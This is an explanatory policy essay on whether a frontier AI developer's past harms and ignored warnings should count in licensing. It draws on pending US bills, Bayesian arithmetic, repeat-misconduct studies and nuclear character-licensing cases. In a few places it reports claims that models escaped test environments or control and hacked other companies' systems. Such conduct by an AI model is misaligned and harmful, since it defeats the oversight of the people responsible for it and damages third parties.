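# Should a company's record of past harms affect its permission to build frontier AI?

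## What permission to build frontier AI means today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can build them. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, followed by Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also compete. Lawmakers are arguing over whether these developers should need a government's permission before they train or release a model. Part of the argument is whether the government should consider only the model or also the developer's record. That record covers past harms, violations and warnings, whether in AI, social media, privacy or security, and what the developer did to repair them. A record test is any rule that lets this record change a permission or its conditions.

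The case for a record test is that past conduct is evidence about future conduct, which is why employers check references and insurers ask about earlier accidents. The case against it is that a model should be judged on its own safety, because a company's honesty or its past mishandling of users' data doesn't change how dangerous a given model is.

Regulators cannot yet measure everything that matters about a model from the outside. They rely on developers to run many of the tests, report bad results as well as good ones, protect the model from theft, and act when something goes wrong after release. If regulators could measure everything themselves, a developer's record would add nothing, so how much it should count depends largely on how much they still rely on developers.

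Campaigners already cite AI companies' past conduct when they argue for regulation, though not necessarily for a record test. On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the leaders of the Senate with Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and many others (ARI, 2026). The signatories complained that leading AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again" and had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. They concluded that government should set binding standards and require independent audits. They were using the industry's conduct to argue for rules covering the whole industry. A record test would treat a developer with a bad history differently from one with a clean history, so a regulator would need evidence about individual companies.

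### Approving a product, licensing a firm

Product approval depends on evidence about one product, while an entity licence depends on the organization that applies for it. The standard examples are medicines for product approval and banks for entity licences. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why American law treats medicines and banks differently. Once a drug has left the factory, it rarely becomes riskier because of what its manufacturer does, but a bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail.

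In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposal for product approval of AI that is now before Congress. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would bar advanced systems from interstate or foreign commerce until they met a set of safety criteria. The Department of Energy would run the programme, and all of the evidence it gathered would concern the system. Examiners would look at the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and testers would attack the system to find weaknesses.

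A government could also require a licence at any of several stages in building a frontier model. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, a proposal on the legal site Lawfare, Smith (2024) identifies three: assembling the computing hardware, training the model on it, and releasing the model to users. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. An earlier Senate bill, S. 5616 of the 118th U.S. Congress, similarly covered the oversight of frontier models, chips and cloud computing in a single section.

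Smith wants to cover more than release because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. For example, a rival state could steal a model trained on a computing cluster with weak security.

Smith's proposed licence conditions cover security, testing and monitoring, but not the applicant's conduct history. Developers would restrict access to the model, run programmes against insider threats and use hardware to protect the weights. They would test for dangerous capabilities at intervals during training, again before release and continuously afterwards. They would also monitor the model's inputs and outputs in use.

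That omission matters most at the training stage. A regulator can test a finished model before release, but before training it can assess only the plan, the building and the applicant. A promise to run an insider-threat programme for the next year is only as reliable as the organization making it, and the obvious way to judge that reliability is to check whether the organization kept earlier promises. At the hardware stage, the relevant record may belong to a different company, the owner of the data centre.

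### The rules in December 2026

No American statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the final order and a draft from May rule that out.

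The order set up a voluntary scheme instead. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order required federal agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. Several developers had already made voluntary agreements for early access on May 5 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, according to the accounting firm EY.

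Ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power, export controls. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the events. In April, Anthropic had announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch and had changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

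The Center for American Progress and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* both call this de facto licensing. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of rules. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

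Mythos's hacking abilities gave the administration a reason based on the model itself. But the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over whether to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Because this kind of permission has no published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the developer's history or its standing with the White House also counted.

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks. More ambitious state bills failed, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the ones that passed mirror what the industry was already doing. ARI objects that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.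 Even so, these laws make developers write down their commitments and report their failures, and a future regulator who wanted to judge developers by their records would start with those documents and reports.

The European Union's AI Act likewise imposes duties on developers without making them apply for a licence. By default, a model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train counts as posing "systemic risk". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists other criteria the regulator can use, including the size of the model and its dataset, and the model's energy consumption, test results and reach (for instance, at least 10,000 registered business users). A scientific panel can also raise an alert about a model that falls below the numerical thresholds. All of these criteria concern the model or its market rather than the developer's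 past conduct.

### The bills before Congress

The fullest federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with higher revenue and AI spending have more duties. A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

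Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes what the Act would require of each tier. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo an annual independent audit. Very large developers would retain an "independent verification organization", a private inspector with a government licence and access to unredacted records at any time. If the inspector found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

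The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding to renew it. The developer could request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington.

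The bill would license inspectors but not developers, so its test of past record applies only to inspectors. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an inspector's licence if it found that models the inspector had verified "have failed to achieve" acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The inspector could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

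On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day three other representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, also bipartisan. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, punish violations with civil penalties and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding their own duties on the same subjects, it would let states go further. Jacobs defended the outline by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. She was using bad conduct as a reason to regulate everybody, as the September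 letter to the Senate did.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would come closer to product approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would owe a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. No text was public in mid-September. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such proof is about the company as much as the model, so a company's history of skipping such steps would be hard to exclude.

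Other proposals differ on who, if anyone, could stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, October 2026). OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluation by CAISI before release. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A few AI bills have clauses on an applicant's character or reputation, but the FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size.

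### Regulating the developer or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should decide what to cover by looking at developers rather than models. Their sample trigger is $1 billion of spending on frontier research and development, either in the past calendar year or planned for the current one. They argue partly that thresholds based on models become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly would not have been covered by the bill. If the threshold were based on dangerous abilities instead, a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

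Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, more fundamentally, that some of the danger lies in the company rather than in any one model. A developer may guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign state steals it, vet new staff carelessly and suffer sabotage, or secretly abolish the internal safeguard against theft and sabotage. Testing a model won't detect any of this. Testing models one at a time also won't reveal a hazard that comes from combining two. As an example, they imagine a company that has both a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge.

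They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split itself up so that no unit reaches the spending threshold. They reply that courts and banking regulators already treat such units as one company, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer to the second, more serious objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far below the threshold.

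In the California report, which the governor requested around the time of that veto, Bommasani and colleagues instead call generic thresholds based on the developer, such as its number of employees, "generally undesirable". They distinguish these from thresholds based on the cost of training, the model's tested abilities, or its impact, such as the number of users. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by headcount, while a rule based on company size could cover a very large company from another industry that is only trying out AI.

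Much of this caution concerns headcount and total revenue, and doesn't apply to a threshold on AI spending. DeepSeek is still a problem for the $1 billion threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act combines two measures, using computing power to determine which developers the law covers and money to determine how much they must do.

This debate over thresholds doesn't settle whether a company's record should count, because a threshold only determines which companies the rules cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the rules should be, and they could range from a duty to disclose to nuclear-style regulation with site licences and continuous inspections. A legislature could select developers by computing power, which the California report would allow as a first filter, and still have the regulator ask each one about its record.

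The entity view still leaves far more room for considering a company's record. If the danger lies partly in how a company guards its secrets, vets its staff and keeps its own rules, then how it did those things before is direct evidence of that danger. Under pure product approval, the record matters only for deciding whether to trust test results the developer supplied.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest asking of any threshold when the quantity becomes known, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether people can agree on how to measure it. A court judgment against a developer does well on the first two questions, because it exists before training starts, when there are no test results for the new model, and anyone can look it up. Agreeing on how to measure a company's record is harder, because two breaches at a company with a billion users may be a worse sign than one breach at a startup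 with a thousand, or a much better one.

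## What a past record can predict

Past harms are informative only if careless developers have more of them than careful ones. Even then, the record is imperfect evidence, because careful developers sometimes have accidents and careless ones sometimes avoid them by luck. A regulator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how far the record should change its view of an applicant.

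Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in every 100 developers are careless, and that 60% of careless developers and 20% of careful ones have a serious past harm on their record. Then 6 careless developers and 18 careful ones have such a record. If a regulator knows nothing else about an applicant, a past harm raises the probability that it is careless from 10% to 25% (6 in 24), but three in four developers with such a record are still careful.

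Suppose the regulator learns instead that the applicant ignored an internal warning, as 40% of careless developers and 4% of careful ones have done. Among the same 100 developers, 4 careless ones and 3.6 careful ones have ignored a warning, so the probability that the applicant is careless rises to about 53%. The ignored warning is stronger evidence than the harm because it is ten times as common among careless developers as among careful ones, while the harm is three times as common. Statisticians call this multiple the likelihood ratio. The odds of carelessness start at 1 to 9, and the regulator multiplies them by the ratio, which gives 3 to 9 for the harm and 10 to 9 for the warning.

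A regulator can therefore learn more from how a firm behaved than from the fact that harm occurred. Accidents depend partly on attackers, users and luck, while a firm mostly controls how it responds to a warning. Investigating a harm can also help the applicant. If the regulator finds that the developer behind the harm had never ignored a warning, the probability falls back from 25% to about 17%. If it finds an ignored warning, the probability rises to 77%. Both figures assume that the two kinds of evidence are independent within each group. In practice, the harm often results from an ignored warning, so the regulator would be counting some evidence twice, and 77% is probably too high.

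The result also depends heavily on the starting share of careless developers. If it were 40%, the same harm would raise the probability to 67%. Nobody has measured this share among frontier developers, so a regulator can't get an exact probability from the formula, but can still use it to work out which kinds of evidence deserve the most weight.

### Correcting for exposure

A firm with more users has more opportunities to cause harm. These opportunities are its exposure, which could be measured in users, hours of operation or factories, depending on the harm.

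Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful firms have 0.1 incidents a year for every 100 million users and careless firms have 0.3. With 3 billion users, a careful firm would average 3 incidents a year and a careless firm 9. With 30 million users, they would average 0.03 and 0.09.

If incidents arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year without any is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the expected number. For the small firm, that is 97.0% if it is careful and 91.4% if it is careless. The likelihood ratio of a clean year is thus only 0.94, and the probability of carelessness falls from 10% to 9.5%. The small firm would need almost twelve clean years in a row to halve the odds that it is careless. The same method gives a likelihood ratio for any number of incidents:

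| One year's record (invented rates) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of carelessness, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million users, no incidents | 0.94 | 9.5% |
| 30 million users, one incident | 2.8 | 24% |
| 3 billion users, three incidents | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| 3 billion users, nine incidents | 49 | 84% |

The large firm's three incidents are evidence that it is careful, while the small firm's single incident is evidence that it is careless. Six or more incidents at the large firm would be evidence of carelessness there too.

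Real incidents can share a cause, so nine leaks from a single software bug are closer to one event than to nine. The number of users is also the wrong measure for some harms. A developer with few customers may hold model weights that are as attractive to a thief as those of a developer with a billion customers.

Correcting for exposure can reverse a ranking of companies by their offences. Simpson and colleagues' study of environmental violations found that firms with more facilities had more offences in total but a lower rate of offending. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) describes this result in a review of 33 studies of corporate offending, each with at least five years of data. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) similarly found that American public companies with repeat offences were much larger than other offenders.

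Company size makes one widely quoted figure hard to interpret. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal resolutions (such as guilty pleas and settlements) involved companies that had already made one with the Justice Department, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *DOJ Invigorates Efforts to Combat Corporate and White Collar Crimes*. Some of these companies may be persistently bad, but some may be so large that even an ordinary rate of offending leads to a new resolution every few years.

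### Blank records and newcomers

A firm has a good record if it had many opportunities to cause harm and caused little, and a blank record if it had few opportunities. A record test that only deducts points for past harms treats the two alike, which favours newcomers. In the table, the firm with 3 billion users and three incidents is much less likely to be careless than the small firm with none, but only the larger firm would lose points.

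Some evidence suggests that new firms are riskier. Hunter (2023), in *Pinpointing persistent polluters*, studied companies that England's Environment Agency pursued between 2000 and 2016 and found that new companies were more likely to reoffend, as were large companies and utilities. Other studies in the review by Kluin and colleagues are more mixed. In one, of 4,621 American firms, older firms had more years with offences, as expected from their longer histories, but younger firms had the higher risk once the researchers controlled for other differences. Two studies of financial misconduct found that age made no difference once they controlled for the firm's complexity.

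Demanding a long good record from every developer would also be a mistake, because it would protect the established ones. A newcomer can't build a record of running frontier models safely until a regulator lets it run one. It makes more sense to leave a newcomer at the starting probability, 10% in the example, and look for other evidence, such as its security arrangements and what its founders did at earlier firms.

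Even an established firm with few reported harms may not have a good record. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has long used past injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), an essay by a University of Pennsylvania researcher, argues that when OSHA relies on injury rates alone, it inspects many firms that fully comply with the rules. Inspectors who rely on these rates also miss firms that under-report injuries and firms whose dangerous conditions haven't yet seriously hurt anyone.

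### Do people repeat misconduct?

The largest studies of repeat misconduct are about people rather than firms. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed every financial adviser registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. Advisers must disclose complaints and disciplinary actions to FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. The study counted 6 of the 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including settled customer disputes and final regulatory actions. It left out complaints that were pending, withdrawn or denied.

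In an average year, 0.6% of advisers had a new case of misconduct. Of the registered advisers with any misconduct on their record, 27% had more than one case. If misconduct were random, only about 6% of them would have been repeat offenders over 11 years, the average adviser's experience. Egan and colleagues calculate about 2%, but comparing that with the 27% exaggerates the gap, because the 2% covers only 3.6 years and the 27% covers whole careers.

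"The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" compares advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with earlier misconduct were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Because of how the comparison was made, the difference can't be explained by repeat offenders working for bad firms or by a bad year for the whole industry.

The effect fades with time. One year after a case of misconduct, an adviser had an 11% chance of another. By the fifth year the chance was about 4%, and by the ninth it was 1.5%, still more than double the ordinary rate. Some of the high first-year rate may come from single incidents that produced disclosures in two successive years, but that can't explain the ninth-year rate. A regulator who used these results would give old misconduct some weight, but much less than recent misconduct.

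Physicians show a similar pattern. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert and colleagues, 2016) covers 66,426 malpractice claims paid between 2005 and 2014 and recorded in a federal register. About 1% of physicians accounted for 32% of the claims. That share is less striking given that only about 6% of physicians had any paid claim in those ten years, and 84% of those had just one. The estimates of later risk are more useful. Physicians with three paid claims had three times the risk of another compared with physicians with one, and a 24% chance of another within two years. For those with six or more, the risk was over 12 times as high, according to Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016).

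The risk also depends on the type of work. Neurosurgeons were four times as likely as psychiatrists to face another claim, so differences between their raw records would mostly reflect their specialties.

Physicians with past paid malpractice claims are more likely to have future ones. In *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023) sorted all 881,876 physicians then in practice by their paid claims from 2009 to 2013 and counted how many had a paid claim in the following five years. The share was 3.3% for physicians with no earlier claims, 12.4% for those with one, 22.4% for those with two and 37.0% for those with three or more. Many physicians regard a claim as bad luck, and Egan and colleagues remarked in passing that malpractice seemed "quite random". Hyman and Lerner's team tested that idea with 10,000 simulations that assigned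 claims to physicians at random, at the average rate for each state. On average, 16 physicians in the simulations had three or more claims in the later period, compared with 883 in reality.

Physicians with one paid malpractice claim had about 3.6 times the average physician's odds of a later claim. That is close to the likelihood ratio of 3 that I made up for a serious harm.

Even so, about 83% of the physicians with a claim in the later period had none in the earlier one. If a licensing board had excluded everyone with two or more claims from 2009 to 2013, it would have removed 5,403 physicians. Of these, 74% had no claim in the next five years, and the exclusion would have covered only 4% of all the physicians who did have one. A record can therefore identify a group with a much higher risk and still miss most of the physicians who later have claims, because the group with clean records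 is much larger. Studdert hoped that hospitals would respond to a bad record with retraining and closer supervision, because a hospital that dismisses a physician may only pass the problem to another employer.

### Do firms repeat it?

A company's record may go out of date faster than a person's, because a company can replace its managers, sell a division or merge with a rival. But its incentives and habits can outlast everyone who works there.

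In studies of firms, a minority commits a large share of offences. Kluin and colleagues give figures from several countries. Of 567 Dutch companies handling large quantities of dangerous chemicals, 11% committed 34% of the violations detected between 2007 and 2021. In Hunter's English study, 528 of 2,952 companies accounted for half of the environmental violations. Another study covered alleged fraud, bribery, environmental and competition offences at 3,385 large American firms between 1996 and 2013. The researchers classed nearly 85% of the firms as never or almost never offending, 12.5% as occasional offenders and 2.9% as frequent offenders. Even the frequent offenders offended less as time went on.

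Several of the studies also found that earlier violations predict later ones, but the result can depend on whether a study compares companies with each other or with their own past. In a study of workplace safety, Simpson and Schell found that companies with more past OSHA violations had more later violations than other companies. But when they followed the same companies over time, they found fewer offences in later years. Both results can be true, because a bad firm can improve and still be worse than its competitors. A regulator can use the first comparison to help judge whether an applicant is riskier than others, and the second to help judge whether it is improving. The improvement may not be due to punishment, because a firm that draws attention after an unusually bad year will tend to look better the next year whatever the regulator does.

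Data on financial advisers give a rough measure of how long a firm's bad record lasts. Egan and colleagues found that when the share of a firm's advisers with misconduct disclosures was one percentage point higher in one year, it was about a third of a point higher the next year. The misconduct rate was also about 37% higher at firms where an owner or executive had a record of misconduct. These are correlations, and they cover only firms that were still active in 2015, so the worst firms may be missing.

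Part of a firm's record reflects the conduct of particular people. Almost half of the advisers with new misconduct left their firm within a year, and 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within the year. They tended to join firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records. A firm's record can therefore improve because offenders have moved to a competitor. If the competitor had a clean record, that record no longer reflects its staff's past conduct. Kluin and colleagues also cite a study in which a change of chief executive lowered the risk of later offences.

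Some repeated violations seem to stem from the company itself. In a study of Dutch inland shipping, a small minority of companies had consistently high numbers of violations over five years, but no group of ships did. This is at least consistent with persistent trouble coming from how a company runs its fleet rather than from particular ships. The evidence is thin, but a record test for AI developers rests on a similar assumption, since developers replace their models every few months.

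Past violations aren't necessarily the best predictor available. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used machine learning to estimate where OSHA inspections would prevent the most injuries. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. It would have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted the most injuries. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers point out that a workplace with a bad history may not be the most hazardous one today.

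Most of this research covers one or two types of offence at a time. One exception is *Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements*, which found that penalties for breaking non-financial rules predicted later corrections to a firm's accounts. This doesn't settle whether misconduct in one industry predicts misconduct in another.

The studies of individuals drew on hundreds of thousands of careers, and the larger studies of firms covered thousands of companies. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, too few to estimate directly how well their past records predict future harm. A regulator would have to rely on results from other industries, and the results for firms support a weaker inference than the figures for advisers and physicians.

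### Watched firms get caught more

Nearly all of these studies count only detected offences. Suppose two firms each commit ten violations a year. If inspectors visit one often and find eight, but visit the other rarely and find two, the first will seem four times as bad. Kluin and colleagues warn that regulators who find a serious violation usually return to check that it was fixed, and may find more violations on that visit. The first violation then appears to predict the later ones partly because it brought the inspectors back.

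Undetected or unpublished misconduct can be very common. Eugene Soltes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, obtained internal data from three Fortune 500 companies, none of which had faced recent criminal or serious civil sanctions. Each had a substantiated violation about every three days, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. A regulator who relied on public sanctions would have had little reason to suspect any of the three.

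Researchers can sometimes check for this bias. Lawyers might be more willing to sue a physician whose earlier claims are public, and claims could then repeat even if the physician's care was no worse than anyone else's. To test this, Hyman and colleagues compared the 19 states that publish paid claims with the rest and found that publication made no significant difference. The Dutch chemical study accounted for the number of inspections and still found groups of companies with distinct patterns of violations.

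Random inspections are a better solution because a firm's history doesn't affect whether it is inspected. Johnson and colleagues studied a programme in which OSHA assigned some inspections at random, and found that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the following five years. So an inspected workplace can have more recorded violations than an uninspected one and still be safer.

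The same problem would arise for AI developers. A developer that runs many tests, invites outside researchers and reports every failure will have a longer record than one that doesn't look for failures. A regulator would need to know how each incident was discovered before counting it against a developer.

### Catastrophes are too rare to count

The studies use past records to predict another malpractice claim, disclosure or violation. But the proposed federal laws on frontier AI mainly address catastrophes, and there is no comparable set of past AI catastrophes from which to learn which developers cause them.

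We can learn little from a clean record when the event is this rare. Suppose ten developers each worked for five years without a catastrophe. Those 50 developer-years would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a catastrophe rate of almost 6% a year for each developer. We also could not tell from them whether careless developers had a higher rate than careful ones.

That missing comparison matters even if a regulator has correctly identified the careless developers. In the earlier example, an ignored warning raised the probability that the applicant was careless from 10% to 53%. Suppose careful developers have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If careless developers have a 1% chance, the warning triples the applicant's estimated risk, from 0.19% to 0.57%. If careless developers have only a 0.2% chance, the same record raises the estimated risk by about 40%.

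A regulator would have to rely on smaller and more frequent events, such as near misses, security lapses and responses to warnings. This assumes that firms that mishandle small problems will also mishandle large ones, which research on other industries gives some reason to doubt. Kluin and colleagues cite a study of environmental violations in which different factors predicted serious and minor offences. In a study of competition law, industries that scored higher on one measure of profitability had more trivial violations but fewer serious ones. A long list of small breaches may therefore be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. An ignored warning about a dangerous model is more relevant, even if nobody was hurt, because preventing a catastrophe may depend on the developer acting on such a warning.

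## Judging an operator's honesty and competence: nuclear licensing

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show which companies are likely to cause them. American nuclear regulators therefore looked at smaller failures, such as falsifying a test record or bullying an inspector, and asked whether a company that tolerated them was fit to run a reactor.

Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, codified as the U.S. Code's *License applications*, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demand whatever information it considers necessary to judge an applicant's technical and financial qualifications, citizenship and "character". The NRC may also revoke a licence over a material false statement in the application, under the U.S. Code's *Revocation of licenses*. The Act doesn't define character, but in licensing law the word means an applicant's honesty and willingness to obey rules, judged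 from conduct. The NRC worked out the details case by case.

In the 1980s a utility needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. A three-member board heard disputes over each application. Its members came from a panel that included lawyers, physicists, engineers and economists, according to a volume of decisions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1984). An appeal board reviewed the rulings, and the commissioners could then take up the case themselves. A hearing could consider a utility's character if local groups that had joined the case raised it as an objection, or if the commissioners ordered a board to look into it.

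### South Texas: can repairs cure a bad record?

Houston Lighting and Power led a group of four owners that was building two reactors near Bay City, Texas. The company had hired the engineering firm Brown & Root to design, build and manage the project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Decision* (1985), an appeal board ruling in the case, counts more than 70 inspections and investigations over about six years, which led to more than 40 notices that the project had broken a rule or a voluntary commitment.

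In a special investigation in the winter of 1979–80, the NRC's staff found 22 violations and confirmed that people on the project had harassed and intimidated quality inspectors. Gutierrez (1982) set out the staff's view of the evidence in *NRC Staff's Proposed Opinion, Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order*. Both companies lacked experience of nuclear construction, and the utility knew too little about the work to control its contractor. Poor methods may have left voids in the structural concrete. The investigators also questioned the welding and the compacted earth under the buildings, and they identified two apparently false statements in the safety report submitted to the NRC. The agency proposed a $100,000 penalty and ordered the utility to explain why it should not have to stop safety-related construction. The utility accepted most of the findings and paid the penalty.

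A citizens' group asked for a hearing on the violations. The commissioners refused to hold a separate one, but in September 1980 they told the board already considering the operating licence to decide early whether the utility's character and competence were grounds for refusing it. They said that either handing too much responsibility to the contractor or failing to keep up with what was happening on the site could be enough. They reasoned that licensing decisions were largely predictions, so they couldn't ignore either failing.

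The board split the problem into separate questions, including whether the utility's record would justify refusal if the board ignored its later corrective actions, and whether those actions gave enough assurance that the utility could now run the plant safely. Separating these questions lets a regulator treat some conduct as impossible to remedy without treating every bad record that way.

To judge character, the board looked at how well the utility had complied with NRC rules, how it had responded to violations, and whether it had been candid with the agency and the other parties. Candour means telling the regulator the full truth without having to be pressed. The board considered a trait only if it had some connection to the standards for nuclear plants. The citizens' group wanted it to consider foresight, judgment, perception, resolve, integrity and values, but the board thought these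 too abstract to help. It accepted that an intentional lack of candour might justify refusal regardless of what the applicant had done to reform.

In March 1984 the board found no basis, so far, for concluding that the utility's character ruled out a licence. The citizens' group appealed, arguing that the utility's conduct before 1980 was the best measure of how it would behave with a licence, and that the board should have disregarded the repairs.

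The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) appeal board called that earlier performance "indisputably poor" and agreed that it might indicate what was to come. But the commissioners had said only that such failings could disqualify an applicant, and the NRC wrote its rules on the assumption that builders will make mistakes and correct them. The citizens' group relied on a broadcasting case, in which a court upheld the refusal to renew a radio licence after a long series of violations. The appeal board replied that the broadcasting regulator had found that station's repairs to be mere "window dressing". It also cited its earlier ruling on the Byron plant in Illinois, which allowed a refusal over bad quality control only if the applicant could neither cure the failings nor overcome them well enough to show that it had built the plant properly. Refusals will be rare under such a rule, because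 an applicant with enough time and money can usually correct some of its failings.

In September 1981, Houston Lighting and Power told the board that it had dismissed Brown & Root as the project's engineer. Bechtel took over the engineering, and Ebasco later took over the construction. Four days after announcing the dismissal, the utility told the board about a consultant's report on Brown & Root's engineering. The report dated from May, the month the hearings began. Because the utility's candour was under examination, the board set aside a later phase of the hearings for evidence on the report.

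In 1986 the board found the applicants' character and competence adequate, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1986). The main ruling, *Partial Initial Decision LBP-86-15* (Bechhoefer, Lamb and Shon, 1986), ran to 382 pages. The Commission based the operating licence for Unit 1 on the 1984 and 1986 rulings. The inquiry had taken nearly six years, but it may not have delayed the plant much, because the plant was still under construction for most of that time.

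### Three Mile Island: does new management clear a company?

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979 wrecked the plant's Unit 2. Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered Unit 1 to stay shut until the Commission had held a public hearing and had reasonable assurance that the owner could run the reactor safely, according to a later appeals court opinion by Judge Stapleton. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the NRC doubted whether the owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), could run Unit 1, but had no concerns about its structure. GPU had operated both reactors through a subsidiary, Metropolitan Edison. In 1982 another subsidiary, GPU Nuclear, took over the licence.

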